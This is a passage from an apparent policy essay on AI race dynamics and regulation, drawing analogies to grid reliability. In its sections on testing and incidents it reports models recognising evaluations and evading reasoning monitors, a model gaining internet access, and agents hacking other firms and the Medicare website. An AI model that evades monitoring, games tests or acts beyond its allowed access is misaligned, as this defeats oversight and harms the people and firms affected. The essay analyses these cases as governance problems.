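It is harder to say whether a loss of public trust would hurt every developer or only the one at fault. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which would reduce careful developers' sales too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a White House meeting in September 2026 that people need confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. How much a careful developer would lose depends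 on whether buyers can tell it from a careless one. After a scandal, a hospital that can judge developers' safeguards may switch supplier, but one that cannot may stop using AI altogether. Better information would therefore shift part of the loss from all developers to the careless one, much as smart meters can show which retail supplier bought too little power.

A catastrophe, such as developers losing control of a very capable model, would be like a grid collapse in that no company could profit from having been careful if the disaster destroyed its customers or the industry. An AI catastrophe could also be worse than any grid collapse so far because the damage could last longer. Engineers restored the grids that failed in 2003 and 2025 within days.

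A retail electricity supplier with 1% of a grid's customers gets only 1% of the benefit from its own reserves. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so each would bear a much larger share of the industry's losses from a shared disaster and has more reason to avoid one. But this doesn't make developers account for losses to people outside the industry.

### The value of being first

An AI developer's safety margin takes time as well as money. A developer that spends another month testing a model may lose the lead, and with it customers, staff and investors who do not come back. Power plant owners do not face this race, because a megawatt-hour is worth the same whether its plant opened first or fifth. An owner who spends another month testing a boiler loses a month's revenue and little else.

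The pressure to cut corners is stronger if doing so also saves time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building highly capable AI without regard for safety is both faster and easier than building it safely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, one expert expects stronger pressure in AI than in the car and chemical industries because of AI's "winner-take-all dynamics".

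In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals its safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Team A's skill is 0.3 higher than Team B's. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, meaning a 50% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, B can choose 0.1 and win, and B prefers a 10% chance of success to none. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where B cannot win even with no safety. A then wins, and disaster follows 70% of the time. If the teams are equally skilled, both reduce their safety to zero.

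More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. But each team in this model decides only once and cannot react to what the others do. Several papers from 2026 relax this assumption or try to measure how strong these effects are.

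### Splitting the race into its causes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the developers' speed comes from the shared danger and how much from the prize for being first. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three identical developers decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn, which reduces the danger at every later stage.

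A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three. If they get through the period without one, each has a business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by about 2.5. If a developer falls a year behind two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning therefore drops from 33% to about 17%.

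A developer will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

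- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, since every developer would like its profits sooner.
- The "hazard externality" accounts for 0.5 points. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so a month of delay has to save three times as much before the developer accepts it.
- The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 points.

A single rule that set the same pace for all three developers would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it would account for the whole danger and, with everyone slowing down together, would not change anyone's odds of winning. The hazard externality closely matches the free riding that leaves a grid with too few operating reserves, but the contest between developers has no equivalent in electricity.

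| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
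| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing the prize while leaving the hazard externality in place closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap.

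These figures describe a scenario and are not measurements. Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability, so the large contest share shows how much the contest would have to contribute to explain that speed. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make developers spend at least half of their computing power on capability. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

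The value of a head start, κ, matters just as much. If κ is half as large, the three developers spend 8% of their computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is twice as large, they go as fast as the model allows and the chance rises to 81%. There is little evidence on the size of κ. Business customers seem to change AI providers quickly, which suggests that a lead wears off and κ is fairly small. A lead in AI that speeds up AI research might last much longer.

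More safety work reduces the risk less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing faster. If every developer raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed speed. Restraint by one company also has a limited effect. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would achieve.

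### When danger stops a race

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a pace and keeps it, whereas real companies can watch one another and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks.

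Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two companies that can race, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Whenever the more advanced company is above it, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced company's position, so a company that is level with a rival determined to keep racing cannot reduce it by slowing down. In electricity, by contrast, the reserves that one careful supplier buys protect the grid whatever the others do.

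Suppose the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose also that a year of full-speed development adds 30% to a company's own profit and takes 20% off its rival's, while safety advances at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, they develop at half speed and their profits grow by about 5%. Racing together therefore pays whenever the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. Two companies that cared only about profit would race at a risk of 4% a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years.

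Against a rival that is sure to keep racing, slowing to half speed costs a company half of the 30% that its own progress would bring, or 15% a year. Between 5% and 15%, racing and restraint can therefore each sustain themselves. Both companies would be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. Above 15%, a company with a lead gains by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival keeps going, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In general, if α is the gain from one's own progress, β is the loss from the rival's and *g* is the speed of safety as a share of full speed, the two limits are

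(1 − *g*) × (α − β) and (1 − *g*) × α.

Besides making models safer, faster safety research lowers both limits, so companies hold back at lower levels of danger. But restraint also depends on where the companies start. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released, so a rival may not notice for months that another company has stopped holding back. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 12% a year and a risk of 5.5%, restraint lasts only if each company would discover the other's cheating within about eight months. At a risk of 10%, restraint could last even if discovery took more than seven years.

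Information made the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but it helps here because the companies can respond to it. A company has reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but it also has reason to slow down if it sees that the rival has done so.

*Racing to Ruin* models companies that can each stop only once, permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where getting further ahead of a stopped rival is no longer worth the risk. If each learns of the other's stop only after a very long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. A company that thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops will not stop either, and if companies have too little trust that their rivals are willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat better monitoring can backfire, because each company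 would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Participants raced in pairs. Each round, they chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending with each round.

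The researchers varied only the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players facing a 90% maximum chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum was higher. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 26%, and each step behind raised them by about a third. A player falls one step behind by staying Safe for two rounds while the opponent plays Unsafe.

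This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of position was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The evidence that players responded to their opponent's last move is stronger, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's theory, in which a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

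In the experiment, an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, like a product failure that sends customers elsewhere. A shared disaster might make players more careful because their opponent's choices would also threaten them, or less careful because part of the damage would fall on someone else. The players were also individuals making quick choices for small stakes, while a developer has lawyers, investors and months to decide.

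### Voluntary pauses and a dropped promise

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for handling severe risks from frontier AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe most of this work as voluntary. The events of 2026 show what happens to such promises when keeping them causes delays.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited the decision in a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The decision is what one would expect from Gan's model, in which a company that pauses alone loses its place in the race and gains only a fraction of the safety that a shared pause would bring. It does not prove that competition was the motive, but it does show that a company can drop a voluntary promise when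 it no longer wants to keep it.

Anthropic still favors slowing down. In September Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up, and in November his company delayed training its next model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back work on the tools pacing would need. Companies in Gan's model would behave similarly, refusing to slow down alone but welcoming a rule that slowed everyone. Critics suspect that such a rule would mainly protect the companies already in front, though it could do that and still reduce danger.

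OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

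These were real safety margins, and no law required them. But the September pause lasted only about 11 days. By Gan's numbers, a delay that short would lower a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 32.7%, whereas a year's delay would halve it. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, since the failure was in its systems and another one could have embarrassed it badly. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop for days to fix a fault it has found, but weak evidence that it would stop for months over a danger that its rivals would go on creating.

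The containment improvements may be more durable than the pauses because they cause little delay once engineers have built them. Competition puts the most pressure on precautions that delay every new model, such as long periods of testing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan quotes from its text and summarises its terms. Each company is to put in place four layers of protection:

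- internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any cyber, biological or chemical dangers;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves open whether the four layers should later become law. It does not require companies to publish the audit results, and it does not limit how fast they develop new models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is "morally binding".

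Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. That follows from his assumptions, but the audits could still help. They may lead companies to do more safety work, or catch a fault like the one that let OpenAI's model reach the internet. If buyers could read the results, the audits could also help careful companies keep their customers after a rival's accident. An outside evaluator that knew how capable each company's unreleased models were could ease the secrecy problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if it told the other companies. The accord does not provide for sharing audit results with buyers or telling companies how capable their rivals' unreleased models are.

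American utilities relied on a similar arrangement until Congress made reliability standards mandatory. Their task was easier, because trimming trees cost a utility money but did not let a neighbouring utility take its customers. The accord's signatories are asking for care from companies that are racing one another.

One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers form a mutual insurer and police each other through it, which is close to Trout's proposal. A mutual could at least charge careless members higher premiums, a penalty the accord lacks. But Gan notes that even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to slow down together would probably raise more.

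### Whether more competitors mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for the view that having fewer AI developers is better. In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational for each company, because dropping out would give up the prize without removing the danger from the others.

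The same paper also contains reasons for doubt. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. A cautious public developer, which would presumably care less about winning, can also improve welfare in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor.

In Gan's results, the effect of adding a developer depends on whether it adds danger. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers share it, each newcomer reduces the share that each company takes into account, and they all race harder. The hurdle rises from 5% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If each newcomer instead brings its own danger, the hurdle peaks at about 8.3% with three developers and falls to about 7.5% with five.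 Beyond three developers, each company races a little less hard because its chance of the prize shrinks. Total risk still rises with every developer added, up to the five he calculates, because there are more sources of danger.

How well AI companies can see what their rivals are doing may matter more than how many rivals they have. *Racing to Ruin* argues that companies will stop by a certain point, however many there are, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. Ten companies under close inspection could be safer than two that hide their work. Gan reaches a related result for an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, each developer's research moves the shared frontier, and the developers slow down to the pace of the common rule. In reality, companies keep some findings private and publish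 others late. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, whom publication would help.

The objection that more competitors need not mean less safety is therefore right about individual companies, which may become no more reckless as the field grows. It is weaker on total danger, because each additional developer is another possible source of disaster. That is a reason to be wary of new developers, but a poor reason to merge existing ones. A merger of American developers would leave Chinese ones in the race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between countries. A merged company would also ignore most of the harm to outsiders. Even under Gan's common rule, which maximises only the developers' own gains, the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

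## Requirements for AI safety margins

To make sure a region has spare capacity, PJM converts the one-in-ten standard into a required number of accredited megawatts and decides how many each plant can claim. It penalises plants that fail in an emergency and bills retail suppliers, whose customers have no other grid to join, for the capacity. FERC supervises the arrangement. A regulator that wanted AI developers to keep a safety margin would likewise need a target, a unit of measurement, an accreditation process, penalties, an enforcer and someone to bill.

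### How much safety to require

An electricity planner can set a reliability target by comparing the cost of a megawatt with the cost of the blackouts it prevents. Estimates of the value of lost load vary widely, but customers lose power every year, and planners can run decades of recorded weather through a model of the grid. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no records for estimating how often to expect one or how much an extra month of testing would lower the chance.

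In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate a spending target. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they weigh safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

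The right amount to spend also depends on how far the money lowers the risk. Jones's assumption amounts to

risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × (1 − ξ)^Y,

where Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that one full year of GDP would remove. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, half of that risk is avoidable, and ξ is one half. People care about their own remaining lives and place no value on future generations. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

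| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

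Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These figures fail a simple check because the baseline policy costs four times what it saves. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error seems to come from mismatched units. Jones's equation measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of a ten-year period, which understates the cost by a factor of ten.

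If both are in years, the baseline case calls for no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Optimal spending is then 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. These two risks are the median estimates Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers. His broad conclusion that spending more than 1% of GDP is justified therefore holds if the researchers' estimates are right, but not if the risk is 1%.

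Reasonable people can thus arrive at any target from zero to a sixth of national income, depending on what they assume about a probability that nobody can measure. The dispute over the one-in-ten standard is tiny by comparison, since it concerns probably less than 1% of the cost of electricity. The value of ξ is also a guess, because nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes.

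Jones also takes the arrival of advanced AI as given, so his calculation leaves out delay, which is a large part of a safety margin. Even 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but they let each developer set its own risk thresholds. The equivalent in electricity would be to let each retail supplier choose its own reserve margin, as long as it published the figure.

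The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closer to setting a target. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), its benchmark is enough mitigation "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This resembles the economist's rule for capacity, but anticipated benefits are easy to inflate. If a developer expects a model to bring $600 billion of benefits, a literal reading would allow a 10% chance of $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $500 billion.

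### No megawatt of safety

An electricity planner can add megawatts from a gas turbine to megawatts from a dam because they do much the same job. AI safety measures such as a month of testing and a locked server room are too different for a regulator to add together.

Inputs, such as the share of a research budget or of computing power that goes to safety, are the easiest things to count but a poor measure of protection. Training a model to follow instructions more closely could count as safety research, but it also improves the product, so a developer could meet a spending rule largely by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Even honest spending can achieve little, and a rule that rewarded safety spending could encourage waste, much as the old utilities' regulated returns did.

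Tests come closer to measuring output. Evaluators can check, for example, whether a model will help with a cyberattack or try to disable its own monitoring. But a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. According to OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a November 2026 review by Mowshowitz, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

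If a model can tell when it is being tested, many tests can fail together. Suppose a regulator uses ten tests, each with a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 20%, and ten more tests of the same kind would hardly change that. PJM made a similar mistake before Winter Storm Elliott by treating gas plant failures as independent. An AI regulator could copy PJM's remedy and give most credit to safeguards that still work when tests fail, such as keeping a model off the internet.

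A regulator might also try to credit developers for the quality of their safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 expert-labelled pairs. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test and found two newer models near chance and one below it. AI models are therefore not ready to judge which research deserves credit, and even human experts disagree often enough to make a financial credit contentious. But judging a research proposal is harder than checking whether a safeguard works, so these results are stronger evidence against paying for research than against inspecting containment.

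In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds the same gap in policy proposals. Regulators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan argues that the power to define those measurements matters more than the wording of a law, because the measurements determine what counts as dangerous. Developers have most of the expertise and data, so they are likely to shape the measurements even if a public body publishes them.

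An outside auditor will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the Illinois law, including by following the developer's own safety framework. A developer could pass every audit with a weak framework, much as California's electricity suppliers met weak obligations before the blackouts of August 2020.

The House bill would also require licensed verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it keeps its promises. The developer would hire and pay the verifier, so the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Khan questions the need for private verifiers. Governments usually license them when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers, and officials could assess those themselves.

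### Penalties before the damage

PJM can fine a power plant's owner after the plant fails, because most owners survive the emergency. A developer whose model causes a disaster may not be able to pay for it, and an AI catastrophe might leave no one to collect a fine. A penalty can therefore prevent a catastrophe only if regulators can impose it beforehand for a missing precaution, as NERC can when a utility lets trees grow too close to a power line.

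The fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, also has to exceed what a developer saves by skipping the precaution. If a month of testing costs a developer $1 billion in lost sales, a $2 billion fine is enough only if the regulator catches more than half of violations. The largest fine under the state laws, $3 million, equals about 24 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Under the House bill, the maximum for most violations would be $1 million a day, so a developer would have to stay in violation for 1,000 days before the fine reached $1 billion.

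Fines in the European Union can be much larger, up to the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter sales rate, or 11 days of sales. A fine that large would justify a good deal of testing, but a company might still take the risk if it expected a few weeks' lead to be worth more than 11 days of sales.

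A power to stop a model works regardless of its developer's finances. The House bill would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

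This power resembles a system operator's power to order rolling blackouts. It is valuable in an emergency, but it is used only once the margin has run out. The government also has to recognise the emergency in time, which is why the bill requires verifiers to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

### The rules that already bind developers

In December 2026, frontier developers face binding safety rules in the European Union and California. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages. The state entries in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

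| Law | When duties apply | Outside checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Officials may demand access to a model to test it | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |
| California | Since January 2026 | None required | $1 million |
| New York | From January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
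| Illinois | Registration from January 2027, safety framework and audit from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois goes furthest because it also requires outside audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was the first state to do so.

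These laws mostly require developers to have a plan and disclose it. They do not require any particular amount of testing, and state officials do not approve models before release. Disclosure still helps because customers and journalists can compare a company's behaviour with its published plan, and a company that drops a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has to do so in public.

The reporting duty omits near misses, where it would be most useful. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website hurt nobody and took no patient records, so it would probably not have qualified. Grid inspectors learn a lot from branches that touch a line without causing a blackout, and an AI regulator needs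 reports of similar near misses. The House bill would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

The EU's rules are stricter. The European Commission requires providers of the most advanced models to notify it when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks that such models create. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards, impose fines and make a company withdraw a model from the market, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

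The office soon faced its first hard case. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered its response to incidents at the AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. By December 6, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month over hacks of four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

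How well the EU rules work depends on the people enforcing them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has only five or so developers to watch, while NERC and its regional bodies oversee more than 1,800 companies and other organisations, but it will probably find qualified staff harder to recruit. Someone inspecting trees near power lines does not need to have worked for the utility, whereas most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, at salaries governments cannot match.

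The United States has no binding federal law of this kind. The White House's June 2026 order made government reviews of advanced models voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The accord that developers signed in September is also voluntary. The FRONTIER Act has been before House committees since its introduction on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

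### An AI version of NERC

Christopher Covino, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, proposed that Congress copy the arrangement it made for the grid after the 2003 blackout. An industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a federal agency would approve the standards and could ask for new ones. The body would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the developers' existing safety commitments. He argued that industry and Congress might accept this more readily than a new regulator, because a Republican bill had proposed a similar body for water utilities with that industry's support.

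Covino expected critics to object to self-policing, lax standards and regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the rules. In response, he proposed strong public oversight and a say for outside groups. NERC took years to require protection against cold, which gives the critics some support.

The small number of AI developers makes capture a bigger worry. If five developers voted under NERC's two-thirds rule, any two of them could block a standard. A developer trailing the leaders would have good reason to vote against any standard that slowed it down, and the leaders might favour rules that newcomers could not afford.

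Still, an official body would solve a legal problem that private cooperation cannot. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information directly, and that a government or private intermediary could pass it on for them. The intermediary could also tell each developer how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, which Fudenberg and Koh's companies need to know before they will hold back.

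### Tradable permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes a requirement based on computing power, which regulators can measure. A regulator would limit the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits up to that limit. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so that one with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

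Suppose a training run uses 10 units of computing power and a permit for one unit costs $50 million. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 needs 15 permits, which cost $750 million. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 8, which cost $400 million. By matching the second developer's safeguards, the first would save $350 million on permits immediately, rather than only after a disaster or a lawsuit.

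A cap on computing power matters as much as the price. Safety rules alone leave developers free to race, but a cap would slow them all together. Such a cap resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety spending does.

The main objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but two training runs of the same size can produce one harmless model and one dangerous one. The scheme therefore depends on setting the multiplier correctly, which is the same unsolved problem as accreditation. A developer also needs its permits before training begins, so evaluators would have to judge it by its plans and earlier models.

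Progress in software would steadily weaken the cap. Ball put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year in 2025. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing power would do roughly five times as much work a year later, and the regulator would have to tighten the cap constantly to hold the pace steady. Christoph acknowledges other difficulties, including developers who split a large run into small ones to stay below the threshold. He also points out that Europe's carbon market began badly, with too many permits and a price crash, but the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Some of that fall would have happened without the scheme.

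### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball would make the requirement optional. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete, and if their methods became outdated, the government could authorise others. Ball prefers certifying companies to certifying individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly and use powerful ones internally before release.

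Legal protection could be worth a lot to developers in ordinary lawsuits, and many would probably accept this bargain to get it. The bargain is weaker for catastrophes, because bankruptcy already limits what the owners can lose, so the protection is worth little to them. Removing a 0.1% chance of a ruinous lawsuit is worth about $0.5 billion to the owners of a $500 billion company, so they would not accept a month of testing that cost them $1 billion in exchange.

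The protection also covers only misuse by customers. No customer was misusing OpenAI's agent when it entered the Medicare website, so the company would have been exposed to the same claims with or without a certificate. Victims of misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer. They would depend for protection on certifiers competing for the developers' business. Ball foresees the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

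### A minimum share of research spending

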